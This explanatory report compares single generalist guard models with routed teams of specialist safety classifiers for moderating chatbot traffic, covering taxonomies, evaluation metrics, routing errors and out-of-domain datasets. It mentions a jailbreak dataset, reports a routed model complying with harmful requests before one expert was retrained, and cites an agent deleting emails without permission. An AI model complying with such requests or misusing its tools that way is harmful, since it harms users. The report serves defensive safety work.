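# Teams of specialist safety models versus single general models for content moderation: how well each adapts and performs out of domain

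## Guard models, specialists and routers

Content moderation means deciding which messages, posts or images break a set of rules, and what to do about them. Online platforms have long used a mix of human reviewers and software for this. Companies that run chatbots now also have to check what users ask and what the chatbot answers. They can do this with a guard model, a classifier that labels a message or conversation safe or unsafe under a policy and often names the kind of harm. Because the guard model is separate from the chatbot, an operator can replace it without retraining the chatbot.

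Most guard models are generalists: one model covers every category of harm in its policy. The alternative is a team of specialists, each trained on one group of harms (or one community, or one task), with a router that selects which of them examine each message. One reason to try a team is that *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark that compared 19 guards across eight domains, found different guards strongest in different domains. Operators most need to know whether a team handles new messages and threats better than a generalist when neither was trained on them.

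### One message, two systems

A chatbot user might write, "My ex blocked me. Write a script that gets into her email, and a text that will scare her into calling me."

Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, set the pattern for generalist guards. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes four inputs that the operator combines into one prompt: a policy of numbered categories describing what each allows and forbids, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The guard then generates text as any language model does. Its first word is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word also serves as a score. If the first word is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. Under a policy with categories for cyberattacks and harassment, the right output for the message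 above is "unsafe" and both codes. If the chatbot refuses the request, a second call that judges only the reply should return "safe".

A routed team divides the job among specialists. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built one such team, RouteGuard, in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. Its five specialists cover agent safety (harm from AI systems that take actions, such as sending mail), cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router, itself a small language model, outputs a set of domains, which for this message might be cybersecurity and social risks. Only those two specialists run, and they examine the message separately. Each can return only labels from its own domain, or "none". If one returns "cyberattack" and the other "harassment", the system outputs both labels.

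If the router wrongly outputs cybersecurity alone, the operator still blocks the message but loses the harassment label. If it wrongly outputs the empty set, called the null route, the message passes as safe. The null route saves most of the computing on ordinary traffic, but it is the only place where a single mistake keeps every specialist from examining a message. Calling an unneeded specialist does less damage, because that specialist can return "none".

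### Taxonomies, and guards that disagree

A taxonomy is the list of harm categories, with definitions, that a guard model is trained or told to use. There is no standard taxonomy. The first Llama Guard had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The email break-in has no category of its own in this list, so it falls under criminal planning, which Meta defined to include crimes that the other categories don't cover. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) records that later versions moved to a 13-hazard list from the industry consortium MLCommons. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 27 categories and more than 80 finer risk types.

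How a policy defines each category matters as much as which categories it lists. Under Meta's self-harm rule, any reply to a person who expressed an intent to hurt themselves was a violation if it lacked links to health resources, even if it was entirely supportive. The self-harm category in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers content that advocates, encourages or gives methods for self-harm. A supportive reply without links is therefore unsafe under Meta's policy and safe under Qwen's, so two guards that applied these policies perfectly would disagree about it. The right policy also depends on the audience. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), which introduces a guard from the games platform Roblox, points out that a policy for a general audience can be too strict for adults in private and dangerously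 lax for children.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard on the same chatbot answers to harmful questions. They measured agreement between the models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. The three models flagged similar shares of answers overall, between 14% and 20%, but on questions about fraud and scams Llama Guard flagged 14.8%, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. ShieldGemma applied four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material), none of which covers fraud. Kappa cannot distinguish policy differences from errors, but the lack of a fraud policy is the likelier explanation for this gap.

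Test datasets also reflect policies, because their annotators decided how to label each message. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into a number out of 100, of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another dataset, Aegis, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. For each dataset, the model and the messages were the same in both modes. So when a guard does badly on an unfamiliar dataset, part of the loss may come from a mismatch in strictness, which the operator could correct by changing a setting.

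### From toxicity scores to written policies

The early tools scored text against fixed categories. Google's Perspective API gave the probability that a comment was toxic, insulting, profane or threatening. OpenAI's moderation service covered eleven categories, and Microsoft's Azure service graded severity in four categories. Inan and colleagues thought these tools a poor fit for chatbots because they did not distinguish the user's role from the assistant's, enforced one fixed policy, offered no way to retrain them and ran on small models. They instead fine-tuned a general language model with 7 billion parameters on roughly 10,000 labelled prompts and responses. *ProGuard* (2025) describes the later development of other open guards such as WildGuard and ShieldGemma, then versions that check images, then guards that reason in text before they give a label. Qwen3Guard, which supports 119 languages,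 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever policy the operator writes, both came out in October 2025. The guard in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a default taxonomy that operators can extend, narrow or replace. Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, has no built-in list. In Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the policy is a yes-or-no question in plain language, and the model returns a score for "yes". Over these three years, much of the policy has moved from the model's weights to its prompt.

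### Votes, teams, cascades and layers

Four ways of combining models go by overlapping names, and evidence about one often does not carry over to another.

In a vote, every model examines every message and the majority label wins. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe when at least two of their three guards flagged it. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version to label training data, keeping an item only if at least two of three language models put it in the same category. Voting cancels errors that the members make independently, but it also overrules a correct flag from the only member whose policy covers the harm. It also takes as much compute as running all the members.

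A routed team runs only the selected specialists, and under the union rule a single flag is enough to block a message. The one specialist with the relevant training can therefore do so alone, but a mistaken specialist can also block a message that the others would allow.

In a cascade, a small model handles most messages and a larger one handles the rest. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), describes this as the usual arrangement on large platforms, where checking every post with a large language model would be too slow and costly, so the large model gets ambiguous cases such as sarcasm. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the company's own cascade, in which small, fast classifiers first pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a reasoning model then reviews it. In some launches,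 safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing. Because the first classifiers select by subject, OpenAI's cascade is also partly a router, and other working systems probably combine the two in the same way.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer sits inside a single network. A gate sends each token (a word or a fragment of one) to a few of several sub-networks, and the gate and sub-networks learn together. Unless the designers add something to force it, no sub-network corresponds to fraud or to self-harm, and an operator cannot replace one with a better one. gpt-oss-safeguard is a single guard built this way. Its download page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active. Mo and colleagues use "MoE" differently, for a comparison system in which a router chooses among five complete guards, each trained on all the categories.

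A "general" model can be either a generalist guard, which is trained in moderation across its whole policy, or a general-purpose model such as GPT-5, which has no training specifically for moderation and works from a prompt. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-safeguard was more accurate than gpt-5-thinking when a model had to apply several policies at once and get all of them right, but gpt-5-thinking did slightly better on ToxicChat. Testing whether dividing the work helps requires comparing a specialist with a generalist guard trained on the same data, because a specialist that beats GPT-5 may not beat that guard.

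The term "specialized" also needs care, because it can describe a single model. ExpGuard, for example, has extra training in finance, medicine and law. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a cut to an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help with misrepresentation, and a guard that doesn't know the term may let it through. ExpGuard deals with this by widening one model's knowledge, without a router or a team of models.

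### Counting errors

In this invented example, a guard checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe (90 harassment and 10 cyberattacks). It flags 120 messages, 80 of them correctly. The counts below show this overall result, then how well the guard named the category of the 100 unsafe messages.

| | Correct | Wrongly applied | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, any kind (all 1,000 messages) | 80 | 40 | 20 | 72.7 |
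| Harassment (100 unsafe messages) | 72 | 4 | 18 | 86.7 |
| Cyberattack (100 unsafe messages) | 2 | 2 | 8 | 28.6 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 120, or 66.7%. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. It equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by that same figure plus the wrong flags and the missed unsafe messages: 160 / (160 + 40 + 20), or 72.7 on a scale to 100. Accuracy makes guards look better than they are when most messages are safe. This guard is 94% accurate, but one that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate, with a recall of zero.

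Two averages can summarize how well a guard names categories. Macro category F1 gives each category equal weight, so it is (86.7 + 28.6) / 2, or 57.7. Micro category F1 pools the counts first, and with 74 correct labels, 6 wrong and 26 missed, it is 82.2. The guard does very poorly on cyberattacks, which lowers the macro score a lot but the micro score only slightly. Mo and colleagues compute both on unsafe messages only, which excludes the 40 false alarms on safe messages, so a category score should be reported with a safe-or-unsafe score.

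Prevalence, the share of messages that are unsafe, changes these results even when the guard stays the same. If prevalence falls from 10% to 1% while the guard's recall and its rate of false alarms on safe messages stay constant, the guard catches 8 of 10 unsafe messages and wrongly flags 44 safe ones. Precision drops from 66.7% to 15.4%, and F1 from 72.7 to 25.8. F1 scores from datasets with different prevalence are therefore not directly comparable.

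All of this assumes a fixed cut-off between safe and unsafe, but a guard that returns a score can be used with any cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which covers every possible cut-off, summarises how well the guard ranks unsafe messages above safe ones. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the proportion of messages that are unsafe. Inan and colleagues used this measure for Llama Guard, but could not compute it for Azure's service or GPT-4 because neither provided probabilities. An AUPRC of 0.85 is not equivalent to an F1 of 85, because a guard can rank messages very well and still have a poor F1 if its cut-off suits another policy.

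### What "adaptable" can mean

A guard model may encounter new data under the same rules, such as different slang, longer conversations, or real users instead of paid testers. The rules may also change while the messages stay the same, or a kind of harm may appear for which there are no training examples. Mo and colleagues mention an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission, which may not fit the usual definitions of either harmful content or cybercrime.

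Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others, and a good test score is sometimes weak evidence of even the ability being tested. On the OpenAI Moderation dataset, which has its own taxonomy, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837 with no adaptation. It reached 0.847 with the dataset's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples per category, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own service. Inan and colleagues present this as adaptation to a new policy. The examples did help, but a guard that ignored the new categories would have scored only 0.01 less than one that used them. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* observes that developers usually train and test a guard within one policy, so most benchmark results can't show whether it adapts to a new one.

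A conventional classifier learns from labelled examples and never receives the policy as an input, so its operator must retrain it when the rules change. gpt-oss-safeguard needs only a new policy text, but OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. The operator of a routed team of conventionally trained specialists can address a new threat by training one more specialist and updating the router, but would have to retrain every specialist if a new policy changed what is allowed in every category.

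## Theory: when dividing the work should help and when it should hurt

Specialists may help because different harms need different rules, and one set of weights may not hold them all equally well. Mo and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy task interference. Training a generalist adjusts the same weights for every example, and two examples may push a weight in opposite directions. For instance, the word "exploit" is a warning sign in a request about someone's server but much less of one in a complaint about an employer. A large model can usually learn the difference from context, but a small one has less capacity and may learn a compromise that suits neither case, so interference should be worse in small guards.

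A specialist also chooses among fewer answers. If content can fall into any combination of 15 categories, a generalist has 2^15, or 32,768, possible sets of labels, while a specialist responsible for three categories has eight. This ratio exaggerates the difference because most of the 32,768 sets never occur, but the specialist still has fewer decision boundaries to learn.

RouteGuard's router faces the same problem as a generalist. It chooses among only 32 sets of domains, but it processes every message with one set of weights, and to use the null route correctly it must distinguish safe from unsafe messages for every kind of harm. If interference is what limits generalists, a routed team should therefore improve on them more in identifying the type of harm than in detecting whether a message is harmful.

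The idea goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), in which Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton jointly trained several small networks and a gate that weighted their outputs. Suppose the right answer is 10 and two equally weighted experts output 4 and 16. If training compares the target with the weighted average, the error is zero, although both experts are wrong and each depends on the other's mistake. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert with the target separately and averaged the squared errors, which gives an error of 36 here. Under this rule, the expert that does best on an example gets more weight on it and learns more from it, so the experts gradually specialise in different parts of the data. RouteGuard's designers instead divided the harms by subject before training.

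Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, measured one form of interference using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. They trained four adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one each for language understanding, mathematics, code and safety, and then merged them into one. After merging, the share of coding problems solved within ten attempts fell from 50.8% to 22.3%, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 91.6% to 84.4%, and the language understanding score fell only from 87.1% to 85.0%. Weights learned for different tasks can therefore conflict badly, but these figures probably overstate the problem for a generalist guard. Joint training can find weights that work for several tasks, which merging finished adapters cannot, and two kinds of harm have more in common than coding and refusing do.

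### What specialists give up

If 10,000 unsafe examples cover five domains evenly, each specialist gets 2,000 examples of the harms it has to catch and can't learn from the other 8,000. People disguise requests for weapons and malware in similar ways, for instance as fiction or research, and a generalist can learn the disguise from one domain and recognise it in the other. RouteGuard's specialists lose less from this division because each starts from a small Qwen3Guard model already trained on many harms.

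Mo and colleagues' training method has another drawback. They train each specialist to name only harms in its own domain, so the cybersecurity specialist learns to return "none" for a violent threat. This prevents specialists from flagging messages in each other's domains, but all of them could return "none" for a new harm that fits no domain well. A generalist has no such boundaries between domains and might label the message unsafe because it slightly resembles several known harms.

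Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, found that dividing the work helped, but that dividing it too finely could hurt. They used 256 language tasks and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. One adapter trained on all the tasks did worse than even a plain average of ten experts' weights, and learned routing among the ten did best of the methods that did not know which task an input came from. One adapter has less capacity than ten, so interference may explain only part of that gap. Narrower training was not always better, since for 58 of the 256 tasks (23%), an adapter trained only on a different task did better than the task's own adapter. Ten adapters that each learned a cluster of similar tasks also beat the 256 single-task adapters when the experimenters picked the matching adapter for every input. For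 guards, this favours a few specialists for groups of related harms over one specialist per category.

### Letting experts compete for data

The designers of a team need some way to decide which examples go to which expert. Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, let the experts compete for them. They took 28,355 prompts from seven safety benchmarks and placed each as a point in a space with seven dimensions, such as harm, privacy and prompt injection. Each expert also has a position in this space, and its influence on a prompt falls with distance. Its share of the prompt is its influence divided by the total influence of all experts:

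share of expert *i* = influence of *i* / sum of all experts' influences

If three experts have influences of 6, 3 and 1 on a prompt, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The shares set how much each expert learns from the prompt, and after training they serve as the router. Each expert moves to wherever its average share is largest, regardless of its accuracy. Because the shares add up to one, an expert can gain share only if others lose it, so it can gain by leaving a crowded area.

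The experts separate only if their influence is narrow enough. For bell-shaped influence of width σ, the paper's stability condition implies that *N* experts starting at the same point move apart if σ² is less than (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1) times the variance of the prompts along the direction in which they vary most. With seven experts, the factor is 5/6. If their influence is wider than this, the experts all stay in the middle and learn the same things.

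In the main experiment, seven expert adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from these shares. The expert with the largest share of a held-out prompt predicted its text best about 90% of the time, against about 15% when the experimenters shuffled the shares among prompts. A weighted mixture of the seven beat a single adapter trained on the pooled data by 0.105 nats, which means it gave the correct next token about 11% more probability on average. However, much of this gain came from having seven models. On a slightly different estimate, the gain was 0.109 nats with the game's weights and 0.066 with equal weights, so averaging without routing kept about 60% of it. The seven experts also took seven times as much training compute as the pooled adapter. Positions from a standard clustering method worked about as well as the game's, so the game itself was not essential.

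On seven unseen datasets of similar kinds, the mixture predicted the full text better than the pooled adapter did, but no mixture beat the pooled adapter on the responses alone. Because these adapters generate text rather than label it, the results are only indirect evidence about guard models. They still suggest that an advantage on familiar data can disappear on new data.

Dividing the work made faults easier to repair in the system Lovett and colleagues studied. After training on data that included unsafe responses, the system complied with 51% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It sent 94% of these requests to the same expert. When the researchers retrained only that expert on safe responses, compliance fell to 2%. Retraining a different expert on the same data had no effect.

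### Routing when the task is new

In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) tested a router on tasks for which it had no matching expert. The experts were 48 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained for one task. The router turns each query into a vector, compares it with the average vector of sample queries from each task, and blends the adapters for the three closest tasks. They scored the results as a percentage of what the adapter trained for the task achieves.

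| What was available for the task | Score |
|---|---|
| The matching adapter and sample queries | 101.2% |
| Sample queries with answers, but no matching adapter | 92.7% |
| Neither, blending three adapters | 88.4% |
| Neither, using one adapter | 81.8% |

Related experts can therefore cover much of a new task, especially if the router calls several of them. Using a small labelled sample of the task to identify which existing adapters suit it recovers some of the remaining loss. But Dhasade and colleagues did not compare the team with one adapter trained on all the tasks, so it is unclear whether a generalist would have lost more or less. Blending also differs from RouteGuard's union rule because a blend of a fraud adapter and a malware adapter may produce behaviour that neither has alone.

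Some choices are hard for a router even on familiar data. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained a router to choose between the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 by picking out the messages that only the larger one would judge correctly. On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard had an F1 of 67 and the large one 71. A perfect router would have reached 81 while using the large guard for only 5% of messages. The trained router's F1 at spotting messages that needed the large guard averaged 50 over six test sets. It was 46 to 50 on the two WildGuardMix tests, and 65 on ToxicChat and 49 on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, neither of which it had trained on. The router was not clearly worse on unfamiliar data, but these scores also depend on the share of messages that need the large guard, which varies between datasets.

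Lee and colleagues also proved a bound on the cost of bad routing:

loss with the router ≤ loss with perfect routing + *M* × √(probability of a wrong choice)

*M* is the root mean square difference between the two guards' losses over all messages. When the guards are similar, *M* is small and the router's choice hardly matters. Specialists differ by design, which makes *M* larger and increases both the benefit of good routing and the harm from bad routing.

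Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found even weaker routing among 15 general-purpose models answering test questions. The best model scored 92.3% and perfect routing would have scored 96.7%, but the best of four routers gained only 9% of that difference, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Chen attributes this to questions containing few clues about which strong model will answer correctly. Routing was easier for Lovett and colleagues because their experts were trained on different subjects, and a prompt's subject is usually visible in its text. For the same reason, routing by kind of harm should be easier than routing by difficulty, at least while the subjects of new messages resemble the old ones.

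### Why a team's errors multiply

A routed team catches an unsafe message only if the router calls a suitable specialist and that specialist then flags it. Its recall is therefore a product:

team recall = router recall × specialist recall

Here router recall is the share of unsafe messages that reach a suitable specialist, and specialist recall is the share of those that it flags. False alarms work the same way. A safe message causes one only if the router calls a specialist unnecessarily and the specialist confirms the mistake:

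team false-alarm rate = false-activation rate × confirmation rate

Both formulas leave out the occasional message that an unsuitable specialist catches by chance, but are otherwise exact if the specialists' rates are measured on the messages the router actually sends them. Rates from separate tests can make the team look worse or better than it is. The unsafe messages that the router misses are probably difficult ones, so specialists may catch a larger share of those they receive than of a full test set. The safe messages that the router wrongly sends to specialists look suspicious, so specialists may wrongly flag a larger share of them than of ordinary safe messages.

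In a hypothetical case, 100 of 1,000 messages are unsafe. The router has a recall of 0.90 and also sends 8% of safe messages to a specialist. The specialists have a recall of 0.95 on the unsafe messages they receive and wrongly flag half of the safe ones. On average, the team catches 100 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 unsafe messages and raises 900 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 36 false alarms. A single guard with a recall of 0.88 and a false-alarm rate of 6% catches 88 and raises 54 false alarms. The first two rows below show this case, and the others show what happens on unfamiliar data if the false-alarm rates stay the same.

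| | Caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, familiar data | 85.5 | 36 | 77.2 |
| Single guard, familiar data | 88.0 | 54 | 72.7 |
| Team, router recall falls to 0.70 | 66.5 | 36 | 65.7 |
| Team, router and specialists each lose a tenth of their recall | 69.3 | 36 | 67.5 |
| Single guard, loses a tenth of its recall | 79.2 | 54 | 67.9 |

With everything else unchanged, the team falls behind the single guard's 72.7 once router recall drops below about 0.82. This comparison slightly favors the single guard, because unfamiliar data would probably hurt it too. But if every model loses a tenth of its recall, the team still goes from 4.5 points ahead to slightly behind, because the loss affects both the router and the specialists. To keep its lead, a team needs components that lose less recall on new data than a generalist does.

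On familiar data the team has the better F1 but misses more unsafe messages, 14.5 against the single guard's 12. Its advantage comes entirely from the second check, which removes half of the router's false alarms. The formulas don't require the second model to be a specialist, and a generalist might do as well. The single guard could also reduce its false alarms by raising its cut-off, though this would lower its recall. A fair test of specialization would therefore include a router followed by generalists and compare the systems at the same false-alarm rate.

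### Votes need different errors

Three guards that are each right 80% of the time can do better by majority vote if their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the vote is right 89.6% of the time. Three identical guards always agree, so their vote is still right only 80% of the time.

Language models are much closer to identical than this calculation needs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters, where *k* is the number of models and φ the average correlation:

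effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39). The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the panel would have reached about 94% if its members' errors had been independent. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

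In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

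Routers and votes benefit from different patterns of error. Chen proved that no router or vote can be right on a larger share of messages than the share that at least one member gets right, and that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine this limit. Suppose each of three guards fails on half of a set of hard messages, and any two fail together on a quarter. In one case, all three fail on a quarter of the messages and exactly one fails on each of the others, so perfect routing and a majority vote are both right 75% of the time. In another, exactly two fail on each of three quarters of the messages and none fails on the rest, so perfect routing is always right, but the vote is right only 25% of the time. The pairwise correlations are zero in both cases. A team of specialists is meant to resemble the second case, so voting is the wrong rule for it.

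There is little direct evidence on how often guard models make the same errors. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's kappas for three guards count agreement on correct labels as well as shared mistakes, so they are not error correlations. Lee and colleagues' results are slightly more informative, because perfect routing between the two Llama Guards leaves only the errors on messages that both get wrong. There were enough of these to limit F1 to 81. The two guards come from the same family, so guards from different developers, or specialists with different training data, may share fewer errors.

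### What a team costs to run

The computation needed to process a message is roughly proportional to the message's length times the model's parameter count. RouteGuard's mid-sized version has a router with 4 billion parameters and five specialists with 0.6 billion each. If the router sends a tenth of the messages to one specialist, the average message passes through 4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 4.06 billion parameters, 1.5% more than with a single 4-billion-parameter guard. Calling all five specialists for that tenth would raise the average to 4.3 billion. The router accounts for nearly all of the computation because it is larger than the specialists and processes every message.

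A 0.6-billion-parameter router would cut the average to 0.66 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as the single guard uses, although Mo and colleagues got lower scores with a router of that size. An operator also has to keep the whole team in memory, which takes 7 billion parameters with the larger router, compared with 4 billion for the single guard. Messages that go to a specialist take longer, because the specialist can't start until the router has finished.

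## What ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation can show about unfamiliar data

To find out how much recall a routed team or a generalist loses on unfamiliar messages, developers usually test it on public datasets that they left out of training. Two of the most common are ToxicChat, which contains messages people sent to a chatbot, and the OpenAI Moderation dataset, which is largely text from web pages.

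### ToxicChat

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses 10,166 messages that people sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between March 30 and April 12, 2023. The researchers kept only the first message of each conversation and removed the few that were not in English. Each message has separate labels for whether it is toxic and whether it is a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules. The definition of toxicity comes from earlier work on offensive language in social media. Some harmful messages contain no offensive words, such as "Could you please provide an IQ ranking based on people's races? Thanks!"

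Four researchers labelled the messages in ToxicChat. They used Google's Perspective API to score the first 7,599 messages and counted the 4,668 with the lowest scores as non-toxic. In a trial, this rule missed one of 48 toxic messages. Two researchers labelled each remaining message and settled disagreements by discussion. About 7% of the messages in the full dataset are toxic, and fewer than 2% are jailbreaks.

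Lin and colleagues also trained separate versions of RoBERTa, a small language model, on each of six older toxicity datasets, on all six together, and on half of ToxicChat. They tested every version on the other half of ToxicChat. The table leaves out the three weakest of the older datasets.

| Training data | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| ConvAbuse (conversations with older chatbots) | 51.6 | 32.3% |
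| RealToxicPrompts (sentences from the web) | 47.7 | 37.7% |
| ToxiGen (text written by GPT-3) | 30.5 | 80.0% |
| All six older datasets | 42.7 | 5.1% |
| ToxicChat's training half | 72.1 | 83.5% |

The model trained on all six datasets did worse than the one trained only on ConvAbuse, and it caught almost none of the jailbreaks that the ToxiGen model caught. This is weak evidence for keeping models separate. Only 20% of the ToxiGen model's flags were correct, so it probably caught many jailbreaks by flagging too many messages. An operator would also have needed labelled ToxicChat messages to learn that the ConvAbuse model was the best choice.

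### The OpenAI Moderation dataset

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the moderation model that OpenAI built for its own services. OpenAI could not publish its customers' text for privacy and legal reasons, so it released 1,680 test samples that came either from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or from language models. Annotators hired through outside vendors labelled the samples using OpenAI's taxonomy.

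The OpenAI Moderation taxonomy has eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and severe forms of the first three (sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence). "I will kill you" counts as violence, although Markov and colleagues note that it may be acceptable in fiction. Roughly a third of the samples are unsafe in at least one category.

Some labels in the OpenAI Moderation dataset are missing. According to OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022), a missing label means that the company does not know whether the sample belongs in that category. Anyone who wants a single safe-or-unsafe label for each sample has to decide how to treat these gaps. If they count missing labels as safe, a guard model's correct flags can be scored as false alarms.

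Markov and colleagues' own experiments suggest that a good score on public text says little about real traffic. They trained models on different data and measured AUPRC, the ranking measure, on samples from OpenAI's services:

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 |

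Texts in the real traffic were usually much longer than those in the public data, and many contained worked examples for the language model to imitate. The OpenAI Moderation dataset contains none of this traffic, so testing a guard on it cannot show whether the guard handles such texts well.

### New sources, policies and threats

Guard developers usually train on collections of prompts and chatbot responses in which unsafe examples are common. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained classifiers on one such collection, Aegis 2.0, and 59% of their training examples were unsafe. ToxicChat, by contrast, is close to a random sample of what people typed, and most of that was harmless. The OpenAI samples also differ from the usual training data because many are passages of text that nobody addressed to a chatbot.

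For most guards, the text in each dataset therefore comes from a new source. The policy is also new, because the annotators followed different rules from the guard's own. Neither dataset contains many new threats.

| | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| New source | Yes, unless the guard trained on messages from the same demonstration | Yes, for guards trained on conversations |
| New policy | Yes, one broad toxicity label | Yes, eight categories with their own definitions |
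| New threat | Hardly, though jailbreaks were new to the tools of 2023 | No, most guards cover these harms |

OpenAI's taxonomy has no category for cyberattacks, fraud or AI agents that misuse their tools. A team like RouteGuard could therefore do well on the OpenAI Moderation dataset even if its cybersecurity and agent-safety specialists were useless, as long as the router rarely called them.

Even a single company can change what a category covers while keeping its name. OpenAI's 2022 dataset defines violence as content that promotes or glorifies violence or celebrates suffering. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines it as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. A plain news report about a fatal car crash fits the second definition but not the first.

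### When a different policy looks like a failure to generalise

Suppose that annotators label 100 of 1,000 messages unsafe. A guard's policy permits 30 of these because they are mild insults. It also forbids 40 requests for help with fraud, which the annotators labelled safe because their policy has no rule about fraud. If the guard applied its own policy perfectly, it would make 70 correct flags, 40 false alarms and 30 misses by the annotators' labels, for an F1 of 66.7.

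Markov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared OpenAI's model with Perspective. OpenAI's model had the higher AUPRC for violence on OpenAI's test samples, 0.737 against 0.520. Perspective had the higher AUPRC for threats, 0.749 against 0.614, on comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed it. OpenAI's model had trained on other Jigsaw comments, so unfamiliar text probably doesn't explain its lower score. Its taxonomy had no exact equivalent of Jigsaw's "threat" category, so the researchers had to use its violence score instead.

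The cut-off can also be a poor match for unfamiliar data. Perspective caught only 2.7% of ToxicChat's toxic messages at the recommended cut-off of 0.7. Lin and colleagues used a cut-off of about 0.04 to screen messages for labelling, which missed only one of the 48 toxic messages in their trial. Perspective therefore ranked toxic messages better than its F1 of 5.3 suggests. But about 40% of the trial messages scored above the lower cut-off, and most of those were harmless, so lowering the cut-off would have replaced most of the misses with false alarms.

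An evaluator can partly separate these causes by reporting a ranking measure such as AUPRC, by choosing the cut-off on a small labelled sample, or by giving the test's policy to a guard that accepts one. The evaluator can also relabel the test data under the guards' own taxonomy, as the RouteGuard paper does with both datasets. Comparing a team with a generalist trained on the same labels also helps, because both systems then start with the same mismatch.

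### How the share of unsafe messages changes F1

A hypothetical guard catches 80% of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 messages when 3.4% are unsafe (as in Markov and colleagues' random sample of OpenAI's traffic), when 7% are unsafe (as in ToxicChat), and when 33% are unsafe (close to the share in the OpenAI Moderation dataset).

| Share unsafe | Caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
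|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 27.2 | 6.8 | 48.3 | 49.7 |
| 7% | 56 | 14 | 46.5 | 64.9 |
| 33% | 264 | 66 | 33.5 | 84.1 |

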